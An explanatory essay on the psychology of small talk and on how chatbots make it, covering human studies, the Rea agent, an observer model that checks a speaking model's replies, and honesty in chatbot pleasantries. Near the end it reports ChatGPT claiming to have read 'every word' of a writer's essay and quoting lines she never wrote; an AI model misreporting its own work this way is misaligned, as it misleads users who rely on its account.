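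So some people probably stick to the weather for longer than they would like. But the strangers in these experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers had chosen the subject, so nobody could seem forward for raising it. A passenger who asks the woman in the next seat about her regrets could seem forward, and if she doesn't want to answer, she has to find a way to refuse. Small talk spares both people this problem, as Goffman's account of face would predict.

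### Acquaintances and belonging

Gillian Sandstrom, a psychologist now at the University of Sussex, became interested in brief encounters because of a woman who sold hot dogs. Sandstrom had started a graduate degree after ten years as a computer programmer. She was older than the other students and didn't feel she fitted in. ABAI's *Amassing the Atoms of Happiness* (2024) quotes her account of passing the hot dog stand every day. She never bought anything, but she and the woman smiled and waved at each other, and Sandstrom felt worse on days when the woman wasn't there.

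The hot dog seller was a weak tie, someone Sandstrom knew only slightly. To study weak ties, she and Elizabeth Dunn gave participants two clickers to carry for six days. Participants pressed one after each interaction with someone close to them and the other after each interaction with anyone else (The Optimist Daily, 2026). Every evening, they rated their happiness and sense of belonging. They were happier and felt more belonging on days when they interacted with more weak ties than usual, according to VegOut's *Psychology says people who avoid self-checkout at the supermarket aren't inefficient*.

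This compares each person's busier and quieter days, so the result can't be explained just by cheerful people having more acquaintances. But people may linger at the counter when they are already having a good day, which could explain it. The click counts also don't separate small talk from waves or requests for directions.

In *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, Sandstrom and Dunn (2014) ran an experiment at a Starbucks in Canada to test whether being sociable with a cashier improves people's mood. They told some customers to smile, make eye contact and chat briefly with the cashier, and others to have their money ready and avoid unnecessary talk. The sociable customers left in a better mood, and the researchers found initial evidence that a feeling of belonging explained why.

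This is the closest thing to an experimental test of the belonging claim, but it has weaknesses. No group bought coffee as usual, so we don't know whether chatting made one group feel better or being brisk made the other feel worse. The sociable instruction also combined a smile, eye contact and conversation. Sandstrom felt better after seeing the hot dog seller without exchanging a word, so a friendly face may have produced most of the effect at Starbucks too. We also don't know how long the feeling lasted, or whether it would persist over many visits.

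### The cost of office chat

Small talk at work takes time from the work itself. *Office Chit-Chat as a Social Ritual*, a 2021 paper by Methot, Rosado-Solomon and colleagues, reports a study that sent full-time employees three short surveys a day for 15 working days. Of the 151 who signed up, 100 completed enough days to analyse. Most were women, and the researchers had recruited them largely through human resources graduates of an American university. In the afternoon, participants reported how much small talk they had made since morning, how they felt and how absorbed they had been in their work. In the evening, they reported on their well-being and on any help they had given colleagues beyond what the job required.

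On days when people made more small talk than usual, they reported more positive social emotions and less concentration. On five-point scales, each extra point of small talk went with 0.10 points more positive social emotion and 0.12 points less concentration.

The effects got smaller by evening. An extra point of small talk was associated with 0.024 of a point more well-being through better mood. It was also associated with 0.022 of a point more helpfulness through better mood and 0.010 of a point less through lost focus. On these figures, office chat does slightly more good than harm, but hardly anyone would notice either on a given day.

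The loss of focus varied with how well people adjust their behaviour to the situation. High self-monitors, who do this well, lost practically no concentration, while the coefficient for low self-monitors was −0.24. Methot and her coauthors suggest that high self-monitors get in and out of a conversation more smoothly. That would fit with how much skill it takes to end one, but they recorded no conversations, so they couldn't check.

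It is less clear whether the chat caused the good mood. People reported both in the same afternoon survey, and morning small talk did not predict afternoon mood. When the researchers reversed the model, mood predicted small talk with a coefficient of 0.35. They preferred their original version partly because small talk had no direct link with evening well-being in the reversed one. But a person who cheers up at eleven may chat more at noon and also have a nicer evening, even if the chat contributed nothing. The researchers controlled for mood first thing in the morning, but this accounts only for moods that started before the first survey.

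### Are people who make more small talk happier?

In 2010 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported that students with higher well-being made less small talk, which seemed to count against small talk altogether. These students also spent less time alone and had more substantive conversations. To avoid relying on people's memories of how they talked, the researchers had 79 students wear a recorder for four days. It captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Talking Your Way to Happiness*. Discover's *Want to be happier?* reports that well-being had a correlation of −0.33 with small talk and 0.28 with substantive talk, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

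The result about small talk did not hold up. *“Eavesdropping on Happiness” Revisited* (Milek et al., 2018) combined data from the original students and three other groups of adults, 486 people in total. Life satisfaction still went with less time alone, more time in conversation and more substantive talk, but it had no reliable association with small talk, even with the original data included. According to the University of Arizona's *Study*, the researchers were surprised to find no difference between introverts and extraverts.

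Young, writing about the reanalysis, noted that two of the four groups were going through major life events and might not resemble people in general. She also stressed that the remaining links are correlations. Satisfied people may attract better conversation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Study Shows No Evidence That Small Talk Harms Well-Being* reports that Mehl would like to "prescribe" people a few more substantive conversations and see what happens.

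This null result doesn't contradict the commuter experiments. Milek and her colleagues compared different people's overall satisfaction with their lives, while Schroeder and her coauthors compared moods at the end of a train journey. A pleasant chat could easily improve someone's morning without changing how they rate their life. Time spent in small talk may also be a poor guide to its value, since one greeting a day could be enough to stay on good terms with a colleague, and nine more would add little.

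### Relationships, and talk as grooming

None of these researchers followed pairs of people to see how small talk affected their relationship. The strangers in the deeper conversations reported how connected they felt, but only just afterwards. Malinowski's claim that talk creates ties therefore remains mostly untested, and its defenders often turn to an argument about evolution.

The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed in 1993 that our ancestors came to maintain alliances by talking, as other primates do by grooming. Monkeys and apes groom one another for far longer than hygiene requires. An animal can groom only one partner at a time, so larger groups have to spend more time grooming. From the relation between brain size and group size in other primates, Dunbar estimated that humans naturally live in groups of about 150. He calculated that in groups of that size, our ancestors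 would have had to spend around 42 per cent of the day grooming, roughly twice as much as any other primate does. Talking solves this problem because a speaker can address several people at once, talk while walking or gathering food, and pass on news about people who aren't there.

Dunbar and his colleagues later listened in on conversations in public places in Britain. Groups rarely grew beyond about four people, so a speaker could have up to three listeners, while a groomer has one partner. About two thirds of conversation time went on social matters such as relationships and personal experiences. Both findings fit the proposal, but they describe how people use language now. People could have started using it for gossip long after it evolved for some other reason.

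The famous estimate of group size is also very uncertain. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues redid the calculation in 2021 with newer data and methods, and got ranges as low as 2 people and as high as 520. Without a reliable group size, we can't say how much grooming the groups would have needed.

Small talk is an awkward case for Dunbar's theory. The theory relies heavily on gossip, which tells people whom to trust, and "nice day" contains no gossip. Small talk does resemble grooming in that each person gives the other a little time and attention. But in Dunbar's account, the advantage of talk is that it takes less time per person than grooming, and this makes small talk a weaker sign of commitment. An hour spent grooming one partner can't be spent on anyone else, while a cheerful remark to three colleagues takes almost no time or effort.

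Sam Roberts and Dunbar came closer to measuring relationships when they followed young people for 18 months after they left school. Friendships tended to weaken, but less so when the friends put more effort into them. Talking more often did the most to prevent the decline for women, and doing things together did the most for men. But these were existing friends, whose conversations presumably went well beyond small talk, and people may call the friends they are already determined to keep. To find out what small talk does for a relationship, researchers would have to ask some pairs of colleagues to chat every day for several months and other pairs to stick to business, then compare how willing they were to help each other with something like moving house.

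## How chatbots make small talk, and how training to help gets in the way

Programs made small talk long before they could understand the replies. *Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) presented Rea, a life-size animated estate agent that talked to people from a projection screen at the MIT Media Lab. Human estate agents chat with clients partly to win their trust, which helps when they go on to ask about money. Bickmore and Cassell wanted to know whether a computer character could do the same.

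Rea's software kept a running score of how close Rea and the user had become, and each topic required a minimum score. When the score was too low for the next question, the program made small talk to raise it. It favoured subjects related to the current one and things any visitor would know about, such as the weather or the laboratory. In a sample interview, Rea complains about the microphone, finds out that the user sponsors the lab and mentions how exhausting the last sponsors' meeting was. It then asks where the user wants to live and how many bedrooms they need. It remarks that Boston has become more expensive before asking, "Anyway, what can you afford?" When the researchers gave closeness less weight, the program skipped the small talk and asked about money in its second question.

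Tom used much the same tactic when he asked Greg about skiing before requesting his Friday off. But Greg's answer could have changed what Tom said next, whereas Rea's software often ignored what people said in reply to its small talk and moved on after any answer.

### Who trusted Rea

Bickmore and Cassell tested Rea on 18 people, mostly students, who pretended to be looking for a flat. A hidden operator picked Rea's lines from a script, which was quicker than speech recognition. Only one of the two versions of the script included small talk. Rea showed everyone a flat that cost twice what they had said they could afford. It then showed them one of the right size that was 50 per cent over their budget, and told them the price was negotiable. Afterwards the participants answered a questionnaire about trust and said how much they would pay for the second flat.

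Small talk raised extroverts' trust in Rea to about the level of introverts, who trusted it about equally with or without small talk. People who took the initiative in the conversation found Rea more engaging with small talk, while people who let Rea lead found it more engaging without. Small talk had no significant effect on the prices people offered. Dividing the 18 people by script and personality left only four or five in each group, so these results needed repeating.

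Bickmore and Cassell's *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents* reports a repeat of the experiment with 58 people, some of whom talked to Rea by telephone. The effect on extroverts reappeared only when they could see Rea, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Introverts trusted Rea most when it was on screen and made no small talk, which was also when extroverts trusted it least.

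The researchers therefore revised their claim. Rea looked away often and smiled only at certain points in the conversation, so on screen it probably seemed introverted when it made no small talk. People may simply have trusted a character that resembled them. Bickmore and Cassell still thought small talk could build trust, and that they had found no general effect partly because Rea didn't build on what people said. This is a reasonable explanation, since much of human small talk depends on replies that would make no sense without the previous remark, but they didn't test it.

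### How much chatbot use is chat

People will chat to a machine when the setting encourages it. Bickmore and Cassell cite a 1999 study of August, an animated character in an information kiosk, which recorded more than 10,000 utterances from over 2,500 users. The kiosk was meant to tell people about restaurants and other local facilities, but about a third of what they said to it was social.

People mostly use ChatGPT to get something done. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49 per cent of messages as asking, 40 per cent as doing and 11 per cent as expressing, which OpenAI defines as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. Expressing is the closest category to small talk, but it also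 covers personal reflection and play, and a classifier might well label "how was your weekend?" as asking. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives 1.9 per cent for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 per cent for games and role-play, but neither category is quite small talk.

In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. They counted "phatic prompts", messages such as "I'll see you later" that serve only a social function. These fell from 2.3 per cent of the sample to 1.6 per cent, a difference of seven prompts that could easily be chance. The drop in politeness is more convincing. In 2023, 16.2 per cent of requests contained a "please", a thank-you or something similar, compared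 with 10.9 per cent in 2025.

Most of the phatic prompts came in the middle of conversations about something else, so few of these users had come just to chat. But the sample may undercount small talk, because people probably share conversations that they find useful or funny, and an exchange of hellos is seldom either. ChatGPT also had many more users by 2025, so the decline in politeness may reflect new users rather than existing users becoming less polite.

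ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even if only one in a hundred were small talk, that would be 25 million a day. These figures leave out companion chatbots, which people use specifically for company, and they don't measure how much people would chat with an assistant that was good at it.

### 150 conversations

In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) studied how well assistants made small talk. They begin with an imaginary care-home resident, Alex, who tells a robot that the weekend weather will be nice and asks how it would spend the time. The robot replies with an accurate forecast, including daytime highs of around 24°C, even though Alex has just shown that he already knows what the weather will be.

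The researchers asked three volunteers to make small talk with three models of the time: ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. Each model was instructed to be "a friendly companion who engages in casual, small talk conversation". Over 15 days the volunteers held 150 conversations of at least ten turns, without knowing which model they were talking to. Two research assistants then rated all 1,547 responses, from both volunteers and models, without being told who had written them.

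They rated each response on four criteria for small talk that the researchers had drawn from work on human conversation: whether it was brief, pleasant in tone, unspecific and coherent, meaning that it kept to related subjects. They also rated each response for four possible motives. An informative response gives facts or guidance, and an assistive one offers help. An expressive response conveys feelings, opinions or experiences (the researchers' example mentions a recent trip to a mountain resort, which a chatbot would have to invent). A person-directed response invites the other person to say more.

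| Average rating | Models | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Wordiness (1 very concise, 5 very wordy) | 4.55 | 1.23 |
| Tone (1 very negative, 5 very positive) | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| Specificity (1 very general, 5 very specific) | 4.54 | 1.66 |
| Coherence (1 not coherent, 5 coherent) | 1.88 | 4.56 |
| Informative (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Assistive (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Expressive (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
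| Person-directed (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The models matched the volunteers only in tone. They wrote far more, went into more detail and wandered between subjects. The volunteers mostly talked about themselves or asked about the other party, and never offered help. About two thirds of the models' motive score came from information and assistance.

The gaps in wordiness, specificity and coherence are probably related, because a long reply has room for more details and more changes of subject. A model that wrote less might have improved on all three. The motive scores add up to about 1 for each side, which suggests that they are shares of a total. If so, a reply with two questions and a paragraph of advice would score low on person-directedness because of the advice.

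The models also got worse as conversations went on. On a five-point scale, their wordiness rose by about 0.10 points with each response and their specificity by 0.11, while their coherence fell by 0.10. Over ten responses, each measure shifted by about a point. The models also became more informative and less person-directed, though their tone stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the models gradually stopped following the opening instruction to make small talk.

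### What the volunteers complained about

The volunteers' comments describe four problems. The first, "dead-end responses", left them with nothing to say. One model told a volunteer to feel free to ask if they had any more questions, then wished them a fantastic weekend and a good hike. Between people, that would be a pre-closing and a farewell. The volunteer wasn't leaving and couldn't see how to continue without forcing the conversation.

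Other replies asked too many questions in one message. When a volunteer mentioned learning the piano, the model asked what had inspired them, what difficulties they'd had and what they liked to play. Unlike the strangers Svennevig studied, it didn't wait for an answer to one question before asking the next.

The researchers call a third problem "emotional loops". When one volunteer mentioned a heavy workload, the model sympathised and asked whether anything specific was adding to the stress. The volunteer felt that it was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole". A friend should probably ask about the workload too, but friends also notice when you have said enough. The model offered no way back to a lighter subject.

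The last complaint was that conversations felt unequal. When a volunteer gave an opinion about phones, the model replied that having friends with iPhones can make it easier to switch. The volunteer felt "reprimanded for conveying an opinion". Goffman would have recognised the problem. People who offer an opinion in small talk want it acknowledged, and replying with considerations instead implies that they hadn't thought it through.

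### Is helpfulness to blame?

Ramnauth and colleagues attribute these faults to how developers build assistants. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on people's judgments of which replies are better, and the judges usually want a thorough answer to a request. This training rewards habits that are a nuisance in small talk. A complete answer leaves the other person little to add, and an offer of help implies that they came with a problem.

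The explanation fits the results well, especially the models' offers of help, which the volunteers never made. It also fits Alex's robot, which treated a question about how to spend a weekend as a request for a forecast. But the study doesn't isolate the cause, because all three models were assistants and the researchers didn't compare any of them with the same model before its helpfulness training, or with a model trained for companionship.

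The instruction was also a single sentence that didn't specify a length. An instruction such as "reply in one short sentence and don't give advice" might have removed much of the difference. The researchers argue that no fixed instruction can adapt to a live conversation. They may be right, but they tested only one vague instruction, which isn't enough to establish that.

### A second model to check the first

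Instead of rewriting the instruction, Ramnauth and colleagues added a second copy of GPT to watch over the first. They call it the observer. The system works like this:

1. The speaking model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, drafts a reply.
2. Software measures the draft. It checks the length against a limit and counts names and descriptive words to estimate how specific the draft is. It estimates coherence by comparing the draft with the previous response, and detects offers of help by measuring how close the wording is to terms such as "help" and "assist".
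3. A separate program scores the tone from −1 to +1, and the observer rejects anything at −0.75 or below as too negative.
4. If the draft passes, the user sees it.
5. If it fails by a little, the user still sees it, but the observer writes a new instruction for the speaking model's next turn, such as a reminder to be more light-hearted.
6. If it fails badly, the observer can make the speaking model rewrite it, up to three times. The system does this only some of the time, to avoid long delays.

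The tone score, C, combines a score for the whole reply with scores for its individual sentences: C = H × w_H + (1/n) × Σ(sᵢ × wᵢ). H is the score for the whole reply, each sᵢ is the score for one of its n sentences, and the w terms are weights the researchers estimated from the first 150 conversations. Sentences are scored separately, so one gloomy sentence can count against a reply that is cheerful overall.

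In the first test, the same volunteers had 50 text conversations with the new system. The observer let 130 of the speaking model's 250 replies through without comment, sent feedback after 106, and triggered a rewrite of 14. The system's replies were shorter, less specific and more coherent than those of ordinary ChatGPT-3.5, and they varied less in how closely they resembled the volunteers' own.

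Those results were to be expected, because the researchers had built the observer to enforce the criteria the assistants then used to judge it, and had based some of its limits on the volunteers' earlier replies. The models' replies also became more positive. The researchers count this as more human-like, but the models in the first study were already slightly more positive than the people.

The second test asked new people for their impressions in their own words. Twenty-five volunteers talked to Jibo, a small robot, three times with the observer and three times without it. Twenty-one were unhappy with the ordinary model, which they described as "rambling" or "like speaking to a wall". One said it treated them like a child who always needed help. With the observer, 23 people called the robot's replies relevant, natural or human-like. Those who commented on the robot's pauses found them awkward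 or slow with the ordinary model, but thoughtful or human-like with the observer.

The researchers then edited videos of five of these volunteers to even out the delays and showed them to 100 people online. On ten-point scales, the viewers rated the robot with the observer 1.84 points higher for casualness, 1.53 for human-likeness, 1.50 for naturalness and 1.01 for responsiveness. One viewer mostly preferred the ordinary model because it seemed more like what it was, "an inanimate object that does not have feelings".

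### How far the 2024 results go

The averages are less precise than they look from 1,547 responses, because half of those responses come from only three volunteers, and another three might have chatted differently. The robot and online tests had more participants and strengthen the case that people notice and dislike an over-helpful conversational partner, but they are weaker evidence for the exact size of the difference.

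The human messages are also an odd baseline, because the volunteers were talking to chatbots. People type tersely to machines, and they may feel little need to add to a long paragraph already on the screen. Colleagues chatting in a corridor would probably also score well for brevity, but their scores might differ from those of people typing to a machine. A fairer baseline would come from two people chatting to each other under the same conditions.

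The criteria leave out a lot of ordinary small talk. People often complain mildly about the heat, the trains or being stuck indoors, and these complaints count as faults when positive replies are preferred. Friends can also be very specific, as when the woman in Pillet-Shore's recordings brought up "those coasters", so the researchers' definition suits strangers better than people who already know each other. None of the three tests measured whether small talk with the machine benefited the person, such as by improving their mood or making them want to talk to it again.

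### Single turns and whole conversations

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) return to these results to argue more broadly that small talk goes wrong over the course of a conversation, in ways that checking single replies can miss. One offer of help is harmless, but when every reply contains one, the other person starts to feel like a customer. They add that a model's default tendencies work against the skill of small talk, so teaching the model what small talk is won't be enough.

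The researchers compare the problem to controlling a robot, which needs a separate safety system because small errors add up. The newer version of the observer gives each rule a threshold and a tolerance. Suppose a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50, and a draft scores 0.47. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer accepts the draft, perhaps with advice to the model for next time. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model has to try again. Small talk needs mostly loose tolerances, because no single departure from a rule matters much. The researchers also find it easier to list what small talk isn't, such as giving advice or trying to persuade, than to specify what a good reply would contain.

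The argument about accumulation is plausible, and the emotional loops support it. But judging by the figures from 2024, the models of that time were also bad at small talk from the first reply. They averaged 4.55 for wordiness and gained only about a point over a conversation, so their earliest replies must already have scored around 4, while the volunteers averaged 1.23.

### Newer models

The 2026 paper restates the earlier findings without testing newer models, which are far more capable than the three in the original study. Research on small talk also lacks a standard test that others could rerun. Janssens and Belpaeme (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots*, point out that a social conversation has no single right answer to score replies against, which makes it hard to train and evaluate models for it. They note that models that can process images are also generally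 designed as assistants.

Existing tests cover parts of the problem. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) reports that a fairly small model gave a fitting one-sentence reply to each of 200 casual remarks. When told that the weather was nice, the model agreed that it was a perfect day to get outside and asked whether the patient had any plans. This is good evidence that a model can keep a single reply short and friendly, but it doesn't show whether the model would still do so by its tenth reply in a conversation.

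Chatbots still seem to be brief only when asked. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skills, includes a prompt that tells models to expect an ordinary conversation and to keep each turn to "about one sentence". *PersonaChatBench* (2026) measured first replies to simulated users who wanted help with a task. Median lengths ranged from 43 to 57 words for five OpenAI models and from 69 to 178 words for 13 models from other developers. Even 43 words would be long for a turn of small talk, but requests for help often deserve a full answer, and the models may well write less when someone only says hello.

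*DialogueForge* (2025) found that models became less convincing at imitating human dialogue as conversations grew longer. But the models were playing chatbot users, so the result may not apply to a chatbot speaking as itself. It is therefore unknown whether current assistants still become wordier and more informative during a friendly chat.

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that something like the emotional loop persists. The study had a model play users who moved between light conversation and painful confessions in a planned order. It then compared replies to equally light remarks from users who had confided something earlier and users who had not. The earlier confidences changed how the models responded, particularly whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. Most of the differences had shrunk but were still detectable after four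 more turns of light conversation.

A person would also remember a confession, so some lasting effect is reasonable. Kwok and colleagues therefore compared eight models with human volunteers in recorded emotional-support conversations. On several measures, the models differed from the humans most consistently when the other person stepped back from personal matters, rather than when they opened up. The simulated users may not behave like real ones, and people giving emotional support aren't making small talk. Still, people need to be able to step back in small talk. Someone who admits to feeling like a fraud at work and then says they might get a latte probably wants to move to a lighter subject.

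## What changes when one party is a machine

Some of the benefits of small talk depend on who is speaking, so a chatbot's small talk might do less for people than Jock's does for Pam. This might be true even if the chatbot had none of the faults that the volunteers complained about, and it kept to one short sentence at a time, gave no advice and noticed when someone wanted a lighter subject.

Small talk eases the tension of silence and shows goodwill. It gives each person a turn at being heard, keeps up an acquaintance, and lets people place each other in a community they share. Each of these functions needs something from both parties, and a chatbot can supply only some of it.

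### Silence

Malinowski and Goffman both thought silence was awkward because of the other person, who might mean harm or might decide that you're dull. An empty chat window poses neither threat, and a user with nothing to say can close it without making an excuse, so a chatbot usually has no tension to relieve.

A talking robot in the same room is a closer match. Some people who chatted with the robot Jibo found its pauses awkward, though a slow website can annoy people in much the same way. A chatbot can also break the silence of an empty house, as a radio does, but unlike a radio it can reply to what you say.

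Train commuters seem to worry more about starting a conversation than about having one. A chatbot has an advantage over a stranger here because it is very unlikely to refuse to talk. A shy person who would otherwise not have chatted at all might chat to it.

### Goodwill

Pam can tell from "morning Pam" that she and Jock are on ordinary terms today, because he could have walked past without speaking. A greeting is a sign of goodwill only if the speaker might have withheld it. A chatbot greets almost everyone who types hello, including people who swore at it the day before. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the approved answer to "Hello" is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and the approved answer to "yooooooooo" is "Yo! What's up?" The greeting matches the user's tone, so users can't learn from it how the chatbot regards them.

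Friendliness can be pleasant even when it's part of the job, though. Starbucks cashiers have to be nice to everyone, and customers who chatted with them in Sandstrom and Dunn's experiment still left in a better mood than customers who were brisk. But a cashier can be a bit warmer to one customer than to another, and a regular would probably notice.

Users can also show goodwill to the machine. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025) that many people say "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT because being kind matters to them, not because they misunderstand how it works. If she is right, these users are being the sort of person they want to be, which is one of the things people do in small talk. No one has been able to show that the chatbot gets anything out of it.

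### Being heard

Malinowski described a bargain in which I listen to your story about a delayed train and you then listen to mine. It works because we both want to talk and each give up some time to let the other do so. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening, since it has no story it would rather tell and nowhere else to be.

For some users that may be the attraction. Jang reported that more and more people had told OpenAI that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to "someone". She thought its "steady, non-judgmental attention" could make a lonely or upset person feel heard, and that being heard is a real need. She gave no figures, and this is a company's account of its customers rather than a study. Still, it's easy to believe, because a chatbot will usually respond to what you wrote, whereas Malinowski's human listener is hardly paying attention.

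A chatbot doesn't need a turn to talk, so small talk with one leaves out the half that is listening to someone else. People still read the chatbot's replies, but they don't learn about anyone's weekend from them. Sandstrom's pilot study and Trinh's experiments suggest that listening may be part of what people enjoy in a conversation.

Jang also worried that if people hand over listening and soothing to systems that are "infinitely patient and positive", they may come to expect something different of each other. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* compares human company to partner dancing, in which people constantly make small adjustments to each other and sometimes step on each other's feet. A person who chatted only to machines would get little practice at adjusting to others. Neither source offers evidence that people become worse listeners,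 and a chatbot might equally give a nervous person useful practice.

### Keeping up an acquaintance

Memory is the best reason to think a chatbot can make small talk the way people do. A chatbot that keeps notes on earlier conversations can ask whether Diana's children are better, as Sally did, and may be less likely than Sally to forget. It could also bring up "those coasters" months later.

Only the person has news to share, however, not the chatbot. When Hana told Beth it was nice to have her back, Beth could infer that her absence had made some difference to the office. A fortnight without messages makes no such difference to a chatbot. Relationships between human acquaintances also cool with neglect, but a chatbot is as available after a year of silence as it was before, so the acquaintance needs no repair.

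People also don't need to stay on good terms with a chatbot in case they want a favour. With a chatbot, Tom could have skipped the question about skiing and made his request. This is convenient, and it means that one of the usual reasons for chatting to a colleague doesn't apply.

The chatbot may also change while the user's side of the acquaintance stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational in January 2026, and in February it made the same model's replies "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it withdrew an older family of models and moved their existing conversations to newer ones. Unlike a new barista who replaces a favourite one without notice, a new model can take over the old one's name and memories and continue in the middle of a conversation.

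When a user signs off with "Talk to you later!", OpenAI wants the assistant to answer in kind, for example with "talk to you soon!" Either Jon or May could have arranged the lunch they kept promising, but in an ordinary chat window only the user decides whether there is a next time.

### A shared community

Ann mentioned that her brother had been at university in Leeds, which gave Ben a rough idea of where she belonged and how her life was connected to his. Small talk can do this only when both people have a place in the world and there is some overlap between those places.

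A chatbot knows far more about Leeds than Ann does, but it has no brother who studied there, so any family connection it claimed would be false. If it sticks to what it knows, it's likely to recite facts about the city, which people who wanted a chat find tiresome. Its best option is probably to ask Ben what he likes about Leeds, which shows interest without claiming common ground.

A chatbot can't do much to give people a sense of belonging either. The hot dog seller mattered to Sandstrom when she felt out of place at her university, and the seller was part of that place. A man who nods to a dozen neighbours is greeting people who use the same bus stop, know some of the same people and will probably still be there next year. A chatbot could offer practical help, as assistants already do, by telling a newcomer about a local choir, and joining it might do more for them than any amount of chat.

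Some people think this underrates what goes on between users and chatbots. *Human-AI relationality is already here* argues that people already have social relationships with AI and should think about what they want from them. A reader who replied to Jang's essay wrote that users were "co-creating meaning through genuine interaction". Even if both are right, the bond they describe is between one person and one chatbot, and it doesn't make the chatbot a neighbour.

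### The argument from formula

The strongest argument that a chatbot can create a tie through small talk is that human small talk is formulaic too, and much of the sympathy in it is, in Malinowski's word, "spurious". If a bored man can create a tie by saying "oh, how awful" about a delayed train, it seems arbitrary to deny that software could do so with the same words.

If people enjoy an exchange because of its rhythm and the chance to respond, as the experiments on dull topics suggest, they may well enjoy it with a machine. But people also draw conclusions from routine remarks. Nancy could tell from Hyla's ordinary greetings that nothing urgent had happened. The bored man spent five minutes hearing about somebody else's train when he could have walked off. People can't draw the same conclusions from a chatbot's words, because it never has urgent news of its own and hasn't given up time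 it wanted for something else.

People may draw these conclusions anyway, as some of the extroverts seem to have done with Rea, so it matters whether a chatbot's pleasantries are true.

### "How are you?"

People aren't especially truthful in small talk themselves. Sacks's *Everyone has to lie* (1975) sets out to show that its title is true, and the best-known case is "how are you?" Answering "awful" invites questions, and people can't tell their troubles to just anyone, so someone who feels awful has to say "fine" to a colleague they can't confide in. Loughborough University's *Everybody has to lie* (2019) sets the exchange in an office corridor, where nobody has time to discuss their troubles.

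OpenAI has published an example of how a chatbot should answer the same question. A user says they feel a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says it is down too because cosmic rays have been flipping its bits, and labels this "Pretending to have feelings". It also rejects a reply in which the assistant says it is a language model without feelings, which it considers neither natural nor empathetic. In the approved reply, the assistant says it is "chugging along as always" but is more interested in the user, and offers to talk or provide a distraction.

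"Chugging along" is true enough of any running machine. Jang defended "I'm doing well," which claims more. She wrote that ChatGPT was likely to say it because it is small talk, and that constant reminders about the model's lack of feelings get "old and distracting". The Model Spec allows natural answers to such pleasantries as long as they are not meant or likely to make the user think the model is human.

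This seems reasonable, and the comparison with Sacks helps to show why. A man who says "fine" on a terrible day hides something his colleague would have asked about, while a chatbot that says "I'm doing well" hides no bad day that anyone knows of. People disagree about whether a chatbot can feel well or ill, and OpenAI tells its models not to make confident claims either way. By that rule, the flat statement "I don't have feelings" is wrong for a second reason, because it is a confident claim about an unsettled question.

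The user's answer to "How are you?" changes too. People say "fine" to a colleague partly to spare the colleague a long story, and partly because they'll have to see each other again tomorrow. Neither reason applies to a chatbot, so a user who feels awful can say so. This may be a relief, but a colleague, unlike a chatbot, might notice the next morning that the user still looks terrible.

### "What did you do this weekend?"

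A chatbot asked about its weekend might answer, "I went up to the mountains, and the views were gorgeous." It might explain that it is an AI and doesn't have weekends. Or it might say, "No weekends for me, I'm afraid. Did you get out in the sun?"

The reply about the mountains has to be made up, because the chatbot didn't go anywhere. Better training could make the story more convincing, but not true. This is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to sound like people, since people fill their small talk with things they have done. Talking about such things is part of what the 2024 study rated as expressiveness, where the models fell well short of the volunteers. A developer who closed that gap by training a model to copy the volunteers would be teaching it to invent experiences.

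Expressive replies can also contain opinions, which are a harder case. If a chatbot says that it prefers one of two titles for a poem, it has at least processed both titles, but whether it has a preference is debatable. A chatbot could also truthfully report something it had done, such as spending the weekend sorting somebody's email, although that would sound more like a progress report than small talk.

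"I'm doing well" normally closes the subject, but the story about a holiday in the mountains invites questions. A friendly person will ask which mountains they were and whether there was any snow, and the chatbot will have to invent each answer. The third reply avoids this and gives the user something easy to respond to. The explanation about being an AI is honest but leaves the user to find something to say, which was one of the volunteers' complaints.

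A chatbot can also make up experiences much more ordinary than a holiday. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It told her it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was actually reading her work, it insisted that it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Friends fairly often tell the white lie "I loved your essay" without having opened it, but Guinzburg was about to rely on ChatGPT's response to choose which essays to use.

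Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot can say something false even if it has no intentions, because words get their meaning from the conventions of the language. Chatbots produce words in line with those conventions, much as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules. On an influential opposing view in the philosophy of language, words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker intends to communicate something. If chatbots have no intentions, that view makes "I went up to the mountains" just a string of letters. Stone and Stojnić reject the view for people as well. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but says "rats" by mistake, didn't intend to use that word, yet the sentence is still false and would lose them the point in a quiz.

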